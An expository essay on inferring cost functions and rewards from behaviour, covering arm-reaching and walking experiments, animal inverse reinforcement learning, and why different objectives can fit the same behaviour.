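Suppose that a person reaches for a vertical bar and may touch it at any height. The reach that uses the least energy ends 10 centimetres above the starting height and the smoothest one ends at 30, and each cost rises with the square of the distance from its own best height. If energy has weight *w* and smoothness 1 − *w*, the total cost of touching the bar at height *h* is

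*w*(*h* − 10)² + (1 − *w*)(*h* − 30)²

which is lowest at *h* = 30 − 20*w*. The person touches the bar at 18 centimetres. A computer that starts with *w* = 0.5 predicts 20, which is too high. It tries 0.7, which gives 16, and then settles on 0.6, which gives 18.

The perfect fit is weak evidence, because any height between 10 and 30 centimetres would have fitted some value of *w*. A second starting position tests the model better. If the best heights from there are 20 and 60 centimetres, the same weights predict 36. A person who touched the bar at 50 could not be minimising this mixture with fixed weights.

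Other methods estimate the weights without computing the optimal movement. The slope of a cost function is zero at its minimum, so these methods put the recorded movement into the mathematical conditions for optimality and look for the weights for which it violates them least. In the example, the slope at 18 centimetres is 40*w* − 24, which is zero when *w* is 0.6.

This is much faster, but the conditions for a real movement involve accelerations and other rates of change, and calculating these magnifies recording errors. If a camera system records the hand's position 100 times a second with a random error of 0.1 millimetres, the acceleration calculated from successive frames has an error of about 2.4 metres per second squared. In a smooth half-metre reach lasting 0.7 seconds, the true acceleration peaks at only about 6 metres per second squared. Researchers can filter the recordings first,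 but *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) still describes such methods as highly sensitive to noise and to mistakes in the model. It criticises the two-level search for being slow and because it can stop at a local optimum.

### Reaching for a bar

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people minimise hand jerk, the rate at which the hand's acceleration changes, squared and added up over the movement. For a reach of distance *D* and duration *T*, the optimal position at time *t* is

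*D*(10*s*³ − 15*s*⁴ + 6*s*⁵), where *s* = *t*/*T*

The hand moves in a straight line, and its peak speed is 1.875 times its average speed. Yoji Uno, Mitsuo Kawato and Ryoji Suzuki suggested in 1989 that people instead minimise changes in torque, the turning force at each joint. In 1998 Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that people minimise endpoint variance, the scatter in where the hand lands. Stronger commands to the muscles are noisier, which makes a jerky reach less accurate, so people might move smoothly only because they want to hit the target. Other researchers proposed that people minimise energy.

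Minimising jerk, torque change or endpoint variance predicts ordinary point-to-point reaches across a table acceptably. These costs predict different endpoints when people can choose where to end the movement, so Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) gave people that choice in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*. Twenty people sat in front of a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall. They looked at it, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip, 20 times from each of five starting postures. The researchers did not say where to touch the bar, but 18 of the 20 people touched much the same part each time they started from a given posture.

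Berret and colleagues modelled the arm as two rigid segments and chose eight basis costs, including hand jerk, torque change, energy and two measures of smoothness at the joints. They left out endpoint variance because their model contained no noise. For each person, they used the two-level search to find one set of weights for all five postures, which required solving about 10,000 forward problems in total.

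On average, energy made up about 40% of the total cost of the best-fitting movements, and joint smoothness about 35%. Energy means the mechanical work done at the joints, and movements are smoother when the joint angles have smaller or steadier accelerations. The mixture was clear in 15 of the 20 people. The percentages are shares of the total cost, not weights, which depend on the units, as they do in metabolic models. In one person, a basis cost with a sizeable weight contributed less than 1% of the total.

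The researchers then fixed the ratio of the two main weights at ten to one for everybody and compared the mixture with each cost alone:

| Cost minimised | Average error in where the finger touched the bar | Curvature of the finger's path |
|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothness | About 5 cm | Wrong direction from two of the postures |
| Energy | About 11 cm | Too strong from the same two postures |
| Energy and joint smoothness | About 8 cm | Close to the recordings |

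Letting people choose the endpoint did distinguish between the cost functions, since minimising the effort of the nerves that drive the muscles gave an error of 23 centimetres. But smoothness alone predicted the endpoint better than the mixture did, and the evidence for including energy comes mainly from the curvature of the paths. The mixture also had an advantage because the researchers chose its ratio after fitting the same movements, while a single cost function has no weights to adjust.

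Another reaching experiment gives less support to the mixture. In *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, a composite cost predicted the arm's position with an average error of 5.5 centimetres. A cost that depended only on the arm's motion had an error of 6.2 centimetres, which was not significantly different. Energy alone gave an error of 15.5 centimetres.

### The same reaches with changing weights

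Mehrdad and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 15 people doing the bar task. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods from machine learning that infer a reward or a cost from behaviour. (Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour.) Their method assumes that people are more likely to make a movement the less it costs:

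probability of the recorded movement = e^(−*C*\*) / Σ e^(−*C*ᵢ)

Here *C*\* is the total cost of the recorded movement, and the sum covers that movement and a set of alternatives. The computer changes the weights to make the recorded movement more probable, then calculates the optimal movement for the new weights. If this movement is closer to the recording than the last attempt, the computer adds it to the alternatives and repeats these steps. The computer still has to solve forward problems, but far fewer of them.

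With this speed, the researchers could let the weights change during a reach, using a new set of seven for every two time steps. They used 75 of the recordings to find a single schedule of weights for all 15 people and all five postures. Its predictions of the joint angles were off by 12.5 degrees on average, compared with 15.7 for fixed weights from a two-level search. This is an improvement of about 20%, but the paper reports 27%, which does not match the errors it lists for the five postures.

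The recovered cost was mostly joint acceleration, with a smaller contribution from torque change. Energy, though a candidate, was no longer a main component. Allowing the weights to change therefore gives a different objective from much the same data. The weight on acceleration was highest near the start and end of the reach. People may care more about smoothness at those moments, but the changing weights could also be compensating for a cost missing from the list, such as endpoint variance.

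### Walking at the lowest cost

Energy is easier to study in walking than in reaching, because researchers can measure it from the gases a person breathes. The power a walker uses, per kilogram of body weight, is roughly *a* + *bv*², where *v* is walking speed. Dividing by speed gives the energy used per metre:

*a*/*v* + *bv*

As with the honeybees' loads, the minimum is where the two terms are equal, so walking uses the least energy per metre at a speed of √(*a*/*b*). With realistic adult values of *a* = 2.0 and *b* = 1.3, this is about 1.2 metres per second, close to people's usual walking speed.

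Part of *a* is the energy a person would use at rest. Subtracting it lowers the speed that uses the least energy per unit distance, and researchers disagree about which version of the cost function fits better. McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025), in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion*, point out that two possible optima and noisy measurements leave a fairly wide range of speeds that a researcher could call optimal.

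Minimising energy can also predict the gait itself. In 2006 Manoj Srinivasan and Andy Ruina modelled a person as a single mass on two weightless legs that could change length, and used a computer to search for the way of moving that took the least work. They did not build walking or running into the model, but at low speeds the search found a walk in which the body swings over a straight leg, and at high speeds it found a run.

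The energy model also makes less obvious predictions. At speeds where walking and running use about the same amount of energy, a mixture of the two uses less energy than either alone. McAllister and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to cover a set distance in a set time. When the required average speed was in this range, the participants walked part of the way and ran the rest. People also slow down for turns and take longer paths to avoid sharp ones, as an energy model predicts.

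But people don't always choose the movement that uses the least energy. Cyclists prefer to pedal at about twice the most economical rate, although this uses only about 5% more energy. People walking downhill normally use more energy than they do when told to relax, probably because their normal gait is more stable. When people had to choose between walking in a crouch, which tires particular muscles, and walking up a slope, which takes more energy, they chose the slope.

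### Moving the energy minimum

People might walk at the step rate that uses the least energy to save energy, or because they have always walked that way. Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, separated these explanations by changing which rate used the least energy. Nine people walked on a treadmill at 1.25 metres per second while wearing motorised braces that resisted the bending of their knees. The resistance increased with step rate in one condition, so that slower steps used the least energy, and decreased with it in the other, which favoured faster steps.

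For the first 12 minutes the walkers kept to their old step frequency. They then spent 15 minutes trying fast and slow steps, partly in time with a metronome. After that, they lowered their step frequency by an average of 5.7% when slow steps took less energy and raised it by 6.9% when fast steps did. With the braces on, the lower and higher frequencies took 8.1% and 4.0% less energy, respectively, than the old one.

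The new frequencies were close to the energy minimum, not to the point where the braces resisted least, so the walkers weren't simply avoiding resistance. When the researchers used the metronome to hold the walkers at a low-resistance frequency and then turned it off, the walkers returned within seconds to the gait that used less energy, although this meant pushing harder against the braces. Selinger and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out every other objective, but any alternative would have to predict changes of about the same size in both directions.

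Later experiments showed that people often don't find the energy minimum by themselves. In *How humans initiate energy optimization and converge on their optimal gaits*, Selinger, Wong and colleagues found that only 6 of 36 people moved to the lower-energy gait without help. Those six had taken more variable steps than the others before the braces came on. Most of the others needed to experience a lower-energy gait first. When the metronome held people at a very low step frequency and then stopped, they drifted to the new optimum over about 20 steps, although they had never tried it. People released from a high frequency went straight back to their old optimum.

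In *Is natural variability in gait sufficient to initiate spontaneous energy optimization*, Wong, Selinger and Donelan (2019) tested whether the variety of ordinary walking could replace the metronome. Ten people walked 2 kilometres outdoors, over slopes and around bends, in braces that made slower steps use less energy. Their gait varied 3.7 times as much as on a treadmill, and they often happened to use the combination of speed and step frequency that required the least energy, which would have saved 8%. After 20 minutes, however, they had not consistently shifted towards it. A larger difference in energy use may not help either, as Simha, Wong and colleagues (2021) report in *Increasing the gradient of energetic cost does not initiate adaptation*.

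Inverse optimal control assumes that the recorded movement is already optimal or nearly so. A researcher who recorded only the first 12 minutes in the braces would have found people wasting energy and might have inferred that they were minimising something other than energy use.

### Worms and pigeons

Researchers can record where animals go, even though they can't instruct most of them to reach for a target or move in time with a metronome. In 2018 Shoichiro Yamaguchi, Honda Naoki and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. Worms that have lived at a constant temperature with food later seek out that temperature, while worms that have starved there avoid it. The researchers tracked worms on a surface that was warmer at one end and inferred how rewarding the worms found each combination of temperature and rate of temperature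 change.

For fed worms, the recovered reward depended on both quantities. It accounted for the worms' movement towards the familiar temperature and their crawling along a line of constant temperature. Looking only at where the worms ended up would have missed this crawling. For starved worms, the reward depended only on temperature. The worms had also learned which temperature to seek or avoid, so the recovered reward reflects their experience of food as well as their evolution.

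Islam (2026), in *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons*, used satellite-positioning records of ten pigeons flying together. Islam assumed that one bird led the flock and that each of the others tracked a bird ahead of it, with a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds taken from an earlier study. In simplified form, each follower minimises

*q* × (distance from the delayed path)² + *r* × (acceleration)²

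added up over the flight. The full version has separate weights for each direction and also penalises differences in velocity. Islam's method is of the kind that uses the conditions for optimality. It requires the flight to satisfy one condition exactly and chooses the weights that come closest to satisfying the other.

Researchers can use the weights to compare how closely a pigeon follows with how much it avoids sharp accelerations, but not to explain why pigeons follow at all. A pigeon might fly in a flock because it is safer from hawks there or more likely to find its way home, but neither benefit is among the basis costs. Islam assumed the objective of tracking another bird and did not test it against other objectives, which is reasonable for the paper's practical aim of designing flocks of drones.

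### Whose cost function is it?

The walkers in motorised knee braces learned the energy-saving step frequency within minutes. Natural selection cannot have fixed that frequency, because their ancestors never wore such braces. McAllister and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a gait can become economical: evolution can shape the body and its nerve circuits, years of practice can refine a person's movements, and the nervous system can keep adjusting them as the person walks. Banga and Sager also name both training and evolution as causes of optimal behaviour. A cost function recovered from movement may therefore be the one the nervous system uses for learning rather than the objective that selection favoured.

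Berret and colleagues suggest that saving energy delays fatigue and that smooth movement protects the joints and muscles, both of which could have helped people's ancestors survive. But the fit to the arm movements is no evidence for this evolutionary history, because people would make the same reaches if they had learned to avoid discomfort.

The nervous system may not measure energy directly, either. In one experiment that McAllister and colleagues describe, researchers changed the gases people breathed according to their step frequency, so that the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in their blood falsely indicated that a different step frequency used less energy. The walkers kept their usual step frequency. The nervous system might instead rely on muscle activity, which usually rises and falls with energy use. This could explain the cyclists' behaviour if muscle activity is a poor guide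 to energy use in cycling, which is too recent for people to have evolved for it.

Some researchers doubt that the nervous system optimises muscle use at all. In *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (2012), people produced forces with their wrist muscles while a computer simulation changed the effect each muscle appeared to have. They largely kept their usual combinations of muscles even when others would have been better, and did the same after real damage to one muscle. When the simulation assumed a different forearm rotation from the real one, people tended to use the muscles that suited their real posture. The paper concludes that the brain recalls good-enough patterns instead of computing the best one.

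The exoskeleton results are the most direct evidence against habit alone, because people guided only by habit would not have raised their step frequency when that saved energy and lowered it when that did. During the first 12 minutes, however, their behaviour looked just like habit. Both results make sense if people store a way of moving that has worked and change it only after experiencing a better one. Defenders of optimal control add that a movement can only become good enough through learning or evolution, which tend to improve it.

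*Feasibility Theory Reconciles and Informs Alternative Approaches to Neuromuscular Control* (Cohn, Szedlák and colleagues, 2018) argues that the two views are compatible. The researchers modelled an index finger that uses seven muscles to press in a given direction. The task sets four conditions on the muscles' activity, leaving a three-dimensional space of patterns that all produce the same force. A person could find one of these patterns by trial and error and keep it as a habit, or could choose among them by their cost.

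This makes habit easier to reconcile with optimisation, but the cost function is no easier to recover. The computer would still fit a set of weights to the movement of a person who had settled on a workable pattern by chance. In the bar example, someone who touched the bar at 18 centimetres out of habit would appear to give energy a weight of 0.6.

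## Why different objectives can fit the same behaviour

An objective is identifiable if the available data could single it out from its rivals. Goodness of fit cannot establish this, because it measures how close one model comes to the data and not whether other models would come just as close. Repeating an observation reduces random error, but it does not help when two objectives predict the same behaviour in the conditions observed. For example, a better camera would not show whether a person touched a bar out of habit or to minimise a cost.

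### One speed, three explanations

The formula for the energy used in walking makes a simple example. An animal walks a distance *D* to a water hole at a steady speed *v*, using power *a* + *bv*². Here *a* is the power it would use at very low speed, and *b* determines how steeply power rises as it walks faster. The walk takes a time *D*/*v*, so the energy used is

*D*(*a*/*v* + *bv*)

Time may matter too, because an animal on the move is not feeding and predators may see it. If each hour is worth *L* units of energy, the cost of the walk rises by *LD*/*v*, and the best speed becomes

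*v* = √((*a* + *L*)/*b*)

Suppose a biologist knows that *b* is 1 and finds that the animal walks at 2 kilometres an hour. If the animal minimises this cost, *a* + *L* must be 4. It may have *a* = 1 and value each hour at 3 units of energy, or it may have *a* = 4 and value only energy. A deadline would also explain the speed. An animal with *a* = 1 that valued only energy would walk at 1 kilometre an hour if it had no deadline, but at 2 if it had to arrive within *D*/2 hours, because going faster would use more energy.

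The table gives the speeds, in kilometres an hour, for a walk of 10 kilometres and a deadline of 5 hours.

| Conditions | *a* = 1, an hour is worth 3 | *a* = 4, only energy matters | *a* = 1, five-hour deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first observed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *b* raised from 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Distance doubled | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *a* raised by 5 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |

The biologist could raise *b* with a harness that pulls back harder the faster the animal walks. An animal with a deadline would keep walking at a speed of 2, while the others would slow to 1. A longer walk with the same deadline would also show which animal has the deadline.

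None of these changes distinguishes the animal that values time from the one with the higher *a*, because their speed depends only on the sum *a* + *L*. Even adding a known amount to *a*, perhaps by cooling the animal so that it burns more energy to keep warm, affects both in the same way. To tell them apart, the biologist has to measure *a*, for example from the oxygen the animal uses. At 2 kilometres an hour, with *b* = 1, the animal uses 5 units of energy an hour if *a* is 1 and 8 if *a* is 4.

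### Where the ambiguity comes from

Some ambiguity is harmless. The best walking speed stays the same if energy is measured in calories instead of joules, which multiplies the whole objective by a constant, or if a fixed amount is added to the objective for every walk. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this representational ambiguity and regard it as superficial. They contrast it with experimental ambiguity, which researchers could remove by observing the agent in other environments.

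Changing the shape of an objective can matter more. An animal that minimised the square of its energy use would still walk at 2 kilometres an hour, because the speed that uses the least energy also has the lowest squared energy use. But suppose it must choose between a route that always uses 10 units of energy and one that uses 4 or 14 with equal probability. The uncertain route uses less energy on average (9 units), but its average squared energy use is higher (106 compared with 100), so the two objectives favour different routes. A biologist who watched animals only on predictable routes could not tell which objective they had.

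Two objectives can also fit the same behaviour if they differ only where there are no data. If walking faster than 3 kilometres an hour risked injury, adding that risk to the objective would not change a best speed of 2 kilometres an hour. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025) give an extreme case in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, where doing nothing is optimal whether the cost of an action rises with its square or its fourth power. Their method is consistent, meaning that with enough data it converges on a cost for which the observed behaviour is optimal. That cost need not be the true one, and they leave the question of whether the true cost can be identified for later research.

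A constraint can replace part of the objective. When *b* is 1, the deadline has the same effect as valuing each hour at 3 units of energy. When *b* is 4, the animal would have to value each hour at 15 units to keep walking at speed 2. The value that matches the constraint's effect therefore changes with the conditions, and a biologist who studies only one set of conditions cannot see that change. Similarly, a cap on oxygen uptake explained the secretion of acetate by *E. coli* almost as well as a different objective did. Banga and Sager, who propose inferring constraints as well as objectives, would also let the objective change during the observations. This is more realistic, but each additional unknown adds another way to fit the same data.

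Mistaken beliefs have a similar effect. An animal with *a* = 1 that cares only about energy will walk at 2 kilometres an hour if its sense of effort always overstates *a* by 3. A biologist who measured its oxygen use would find that *a* is 1 and wrongly conclude that the animal valued each hour at 3 units. Tests with the harness, the longer walk and the cold would not reveal the error, because the false belief and the value on time predict the same speed in each. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, notes that when a model leaves out something that affects choices, the inferred reward can include the effects of people's beliefs and constraints.

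The review also describes how the size of rewards and the noise in choices can offset each other. Many models assume that an animal picks better options more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Doubling every reward and also doubling the noise leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't show whether an animal values the rewards highly and chooses with a lot of noise, or values them less and chooses with less noise.

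### Which feedback rules are optimal for some cost

Engineers studied the inverse problem before most biologists did. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which costs, if any, a given control law minimises. A control law is a rule for choosing an action from the current state of a system, such as how hard to push back when something tilts. Kalman assumed that the system and the rule are linear and do not change over time, and that the controller can measure every state variable. He also assumed a single control variable and a cost that adds up squared quantities.

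A bird balancing on a branch shows what he found. Let *x* be how far the bird leans from upright. Without any correction, the lean grows at a rate equal to *x*. The bird corrects it at a rate *u* = *kx*, so that

d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *kx*

Suppose that the bird minimises *qx*² + *u*², added up over time, where *q* is the weight on leaning compared with effort. The best rule has *k* = 1 + √(1 + *q*), so a biologist who measures *k* can work backwards:

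*q* = *k*(*k* − 2)

A bird with *k* = 3 has *q* = 3. Any *k* above 1 keeps the bird on the branch, but *k* = 1.5 gives *q* = −0.75, which would mean the bird benefits from leaning. No cost function of this form that penalises leaning can explain a bird with *k* = 1.5, even though the bird stays balanced.

Kalman's general theorem is that a stable control law is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components. For the bird, its square at frequency *ω* is

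(*ω*² + (*k* − 1)²)/(*ω*² + 1)

which is at least 1 whenever *k* is 2 or more. The theorem shows that behaviour can refute the hypothesis that an animal is minimising a cost, provided that the biologist first restricts which costs to allow.

If the cost can be chosen without restrictions, no behaviour can refute the claim that it is optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, point out that every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost. For example, a bird that falls off its branch is behaving optimally if falling lowers the cost. Obermayer and Muckler therefore adopted Kalman's assumptions when they applied the inverse method to mathematical models of people operating controls, such as those of an aircraft. Their results were inconclusive.

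Even a successful inference within Kalman's class of costs would not show that the true cost is a sum of squares. Obermayer and Muckler cite a 1958 result by Sherman: when a signal's variations follow a bell curve, the predictor that minimises the average squared error also minimises the average of any other penalty that rises with the size of the error. A person who tracked such a signal as well as possible could therefore be minimising squared error or any of these other penalties. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the conditions under which two different costs have the same optimal control law in a given system.

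### Rewards that lead to the same decisions

The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and foraging bees were an early example. A bee might weigh nectar against flight distance, time and danger from predators, and nobody knows in advance how much each counts. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell listed finding what "a natural system" optimises as one use of such methods.

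They described an agent that moves between a limited number of states, such as places or levels of hunger, and follows a policy, a rule that gives its action in each state. They assumed that its reward depends only on the state, that the policy is optimal, and that the researcher knows where each action leads. A reward function then fits the behaviour if, in every state, the observed action leads to at least as much future reward as any other action would.

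A reward that is the same in every state, such as zero, fits any behaviour. Nothing the animal does changes how much reward it receives, so every policy is optimal, including the one it follows. To avoid such trivial answers, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and preferring rewards that are zero in most states.

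Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, tried this on a simulated agent in a grid of 256 squares. The best policy for the recovered reward matched the true policy on 94% of the squares. The recovered reward had a similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 means the same pattern and a random reward would score about 0. The tie-breaking rules worked fairly well here, but they are assumptions about what rewards are usually like. If the preference for small rewards is strong enough, the method again recovers a reward of zero everywhere.

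The original method also tends to return zero when an agent alternates between conflicting goals, as when an animal looks for food and then for shelter. Zhu and colleagues solve this by dividing the recording into periods and inferring a separate reward for each. In their test, a simulated snake chased one reward after another, and they supplied the times when the reward moved, whereas a biologist would have to work out when an animal's goal had changed.

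Some less obvious changes to a reward also leave behaviour unchanged. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell showed that one can assign any number Φ to each state and then add

*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. The discount factor *γ* measures how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Suppose that a bird can reach its breeding ground directly or by way of a lake. Ignore discounting, and let Φ be 3 at the lake and 0 elsewhere. The bird gains 3 when it arrives at the lake and loses 3 when it leaves, so the total for a complete journey is the same as before. A bird that likes arriving at the lake and equally dislikes leaving it will choose the same routes as one that is indifferent to the lake.

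Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that these additions, along with multiplying the reward by a positive number, are the only changes that preserve the optimal policies in every environment. In a particular environment, other changes may preserve them. For example, if no available route passes a lake, any reward for visiting lakes will fit the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse and colleagues (2022), describes the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies.

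Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found every reward that fits a given policy in a known environment. They assumed that the agent chooses at random but favours better actions, so that it takes every action sometimes. If it takes action *a* in state *s* with probability *π*(*a*|*s*), the reward must be

*f*(*s*, *a*) = *λ* log *π*(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′|*s*, *a*)*v*(*s*′)

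Here *λ* measures how random the choices are, and *T* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. The numbers *v* give the value of being in each state, including all future rewards, and they can be any numbers. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The observed probabilities provide only 30 independent numbers, because the four in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 10 unknowns, the values *v*, which a biologist cannot learn from the policy. The animal's choices depend on both immediate and expected future rewards, and a biologist who observes it in only one environment cannot separate the two.

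Recent results generalise this limit but do not remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a version that the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar published in 2002, and notes that the ambiguity remains however rich the data are. If the reward depends only on the state, it can be identified up to a constant in suitable environments, but that assumption is a poor one for animals because acting uses energy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the ambiguity result to continuous states and actions, and adds a further source of ambiguity, which is that the reward can change in situations the behaviour never reaches.

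Researchers can also add a convention that selects one of the rewards that fit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. The calculation then gives a single answer, but the convention is no evidence that this reward is the true one. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers agents whose best action depends on what others do. Recovering the exact reward can be impossible, so the paper's method searches for a reward that leads to approximately the same behaviour.

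### Telling goals from mistakes

The theorems so far assume that the agent chooses well, or at least that its errors are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases. Even an observer who knows the environment and the agent's behaviour in every state cannot rule out any reward from the behaviour alone, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

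"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that some absurd explanations of behaviour are among the simplest, so preferring simple explanations does not rule them out. The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. In one absurd explanation, the agent has no goals and its planner just produces the behaviour. In another, the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does in each situation, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward. Both explanations are only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour, which any explanation has to contain in some form.

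Preferring the simpler explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. The animal walking to the water hole may be good at saving energy, or it may want to waste as much energy as possible but always choose the worst way of doing so. The second explanation only reverses the sign of the reward and the planner, so it is about as simple as the first. The animal would walk at the same speed in every environment under both explanations, so more experiments of the usual kind would not separate them.

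Armstrong and Mindermann proved these results for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was the shortest, but only if they already knew the explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person's goals and biases would be longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to include many details. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

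Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider treating human biases as efficient uses of limited thinking in ancestral environments, but object that this would be extremely difficult in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

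An animal that tries to save energy and succeeds behaves identically to one that tries to waste energy and fails. This is less of a problem when the question is what selection favoured, because a biologist can measure whether animals that save energy survive better. If they do, selection did not favour wasting energy, whatever the animals want. Such measurements do not reveal an animal's own goals, because selection acts on its behaviour, which is the same in both cases.

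### Observing the same animal in several environments

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are often enough to recover an agent's reward up to a constant. The agent must have the same reward in both, and the environments must differ enough in where actions lead or in how much the agent discounts the future. The researcher must also know where actions lead, how much the agent discounts the future in each environment, and how random its choices are.

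Suppose that a monkey can eat leaves where it is or walk to a fig tree. In the model used by Cao and colleagues, with *λ* = 1, the probability that it walks is

1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the value of walking minus the value of eating leaves. If it walks 88% of the time, *d* is about 2. It may enjoy the walk, or it may dislike the walk and value figs highly. A biologist now removes the figs on half of the days. The monkey learns how often they are missing but cannot tell on which days until it arrives. If it now walks only 27% of the time, *d* has fallen to about −1. Halving the chance of figs reduced the value of walking by 3, so the figs are worth 6, and the walk itself is worth 4 less than eating leaves.

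The two environments must not be too alike. Cao and colleagues note that when they are, small errors in the estimated choices can have large effects. For example, if the biologist removed the figs on only 5% of days, the monkey should walk 85% of the time. An estimate of 87% would put the value of the figs at about 2, and an estimate of 82% would put it at about 10. The calculation also assumes that figs are worth the same in both environments, which would be wrong if the monkey valued them more when they were scarce.

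Amin and Singh calculated that if a researcher could choose any environment, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. For more realistic cases, they proposed choosing each new environment to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. A biologist studying the walking animal would follow the same logic by trying the harness before collecting more data on level ground.

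Comparing agents with different discount factors, instead of agents in different places, is harder when the discount factors are unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tested simulated agents that shared a reward but discounted the future differently. In a toy problem with only two agents, every pair of discount factors had a reward that reproduced both agents' behaviour. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With the full set of agents, only the true discount factors had a reward that reproduced all the agents' behaviour.

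According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), earlier mathematical studies of this ambiguity all assumed exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. This assumption may be wrong for many animals, since pigeons and people often respond more strongly to a short delay than exponential discounting predicts.

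### Measurements and predictions

Measuring a constraint separately can resolve an ambiguity that no change of environment would. If the biologist finds that *a* is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the speed is exactly 2, an hour must be worth between 2.8 and 3.2 units of energy. If the speed could be between 1.9 and 2.1, the range widens to between 2.4 and 3.6. Both ranges assume that the animal judges its effort correctly and has no deadline.

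Beliefs are harder to measure than oxygen use, but researchers can sometimes infer them by making assumptions about what the animal knows. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that an agent knows the structure of its task, may be wrong about the details, and acts rationally on what it believes. It demonstrates the method on simulated agents catching fireflies in a virtual world, a task neuroscientists have also used. In the walking example, this method could not distinguish an overestimate of *a* from a value placed on time without other evidence about one of them.

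Researchers can also fit an objective to some of the data and predict the rest. This guards against a model with so many adjustable weights that it fits random errors. But it cannot separate objectives that predict the same results for the data held back. The animal with *a* = 1 that values time and the animal with *a* = 4 that does not would pass every test that varied only *b* or the distance, with the same score. To separate such objectives, researchers have to hold back data from conditions in which they predict different behaviour, as in the bumblebee experiment with slippery flowers.

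When several objectives remain after these tests, the biologist can report all of them. In the walking example, before anyone measures *a*, the biologist would report the deadline and every pair of positive *a* and *L* that adds up to 4. If these are the only possible explanations, an hour is worth at most 4 units of energy to the animal, and the biologist can state this limit without choosing among them. The companion method to invFBA gives a similar range for each weight in a cell's objective.

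The set of objectives that fit a behaviour depends on the candidates the biologist considered. For the hamster cells, the objectives CellTarget inferred changed with the list of reactions that could carry a weight, although the fit stayed the same. The set also depends on how close to the optimum the animal has to be. Walking at 2.4 kilometres an hour instead of 2 would raise the cost by less than 2%, but a biologist who took 2.4 to be the exact optimum would infer that *a* + *L* is 5.8 instead of 4.

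## Traits that serve several objectives at once

A bird may use the same beak to crack seeds and to catch insects, and the best beak for one task is rarely the best for the other. A biologist who doesn't know how much each task matters to fitness can still work out which beaks selection should eliminate. Suppose that a hypothetical bird has four options:

| Beak | Seeds cracked per minute | Insects caught per minute |
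|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 10 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good for every objective and better for at least one. Beak B dominates beak C because it is better for both seeds and insects. None of A, B and D dominates another. They make up the Pareto front, the set of options from which the bird cannot improve at one task without getting worse at the other. As long as fitness rises with performance at both tasks, C cannot be the best beak, whatever the relative importance of seeds and insects.

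### What a weighted sum can miss

Researchers who study metabolism and arm movements often combine several objectives into a weighted sum. Doncieux and colleagues point out that they must choose the weight of each objective in advance to predict behaviour from this sum. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Biological Networks* notes that the calculation then gives only one solution, which hides the trade-off between the objectives.

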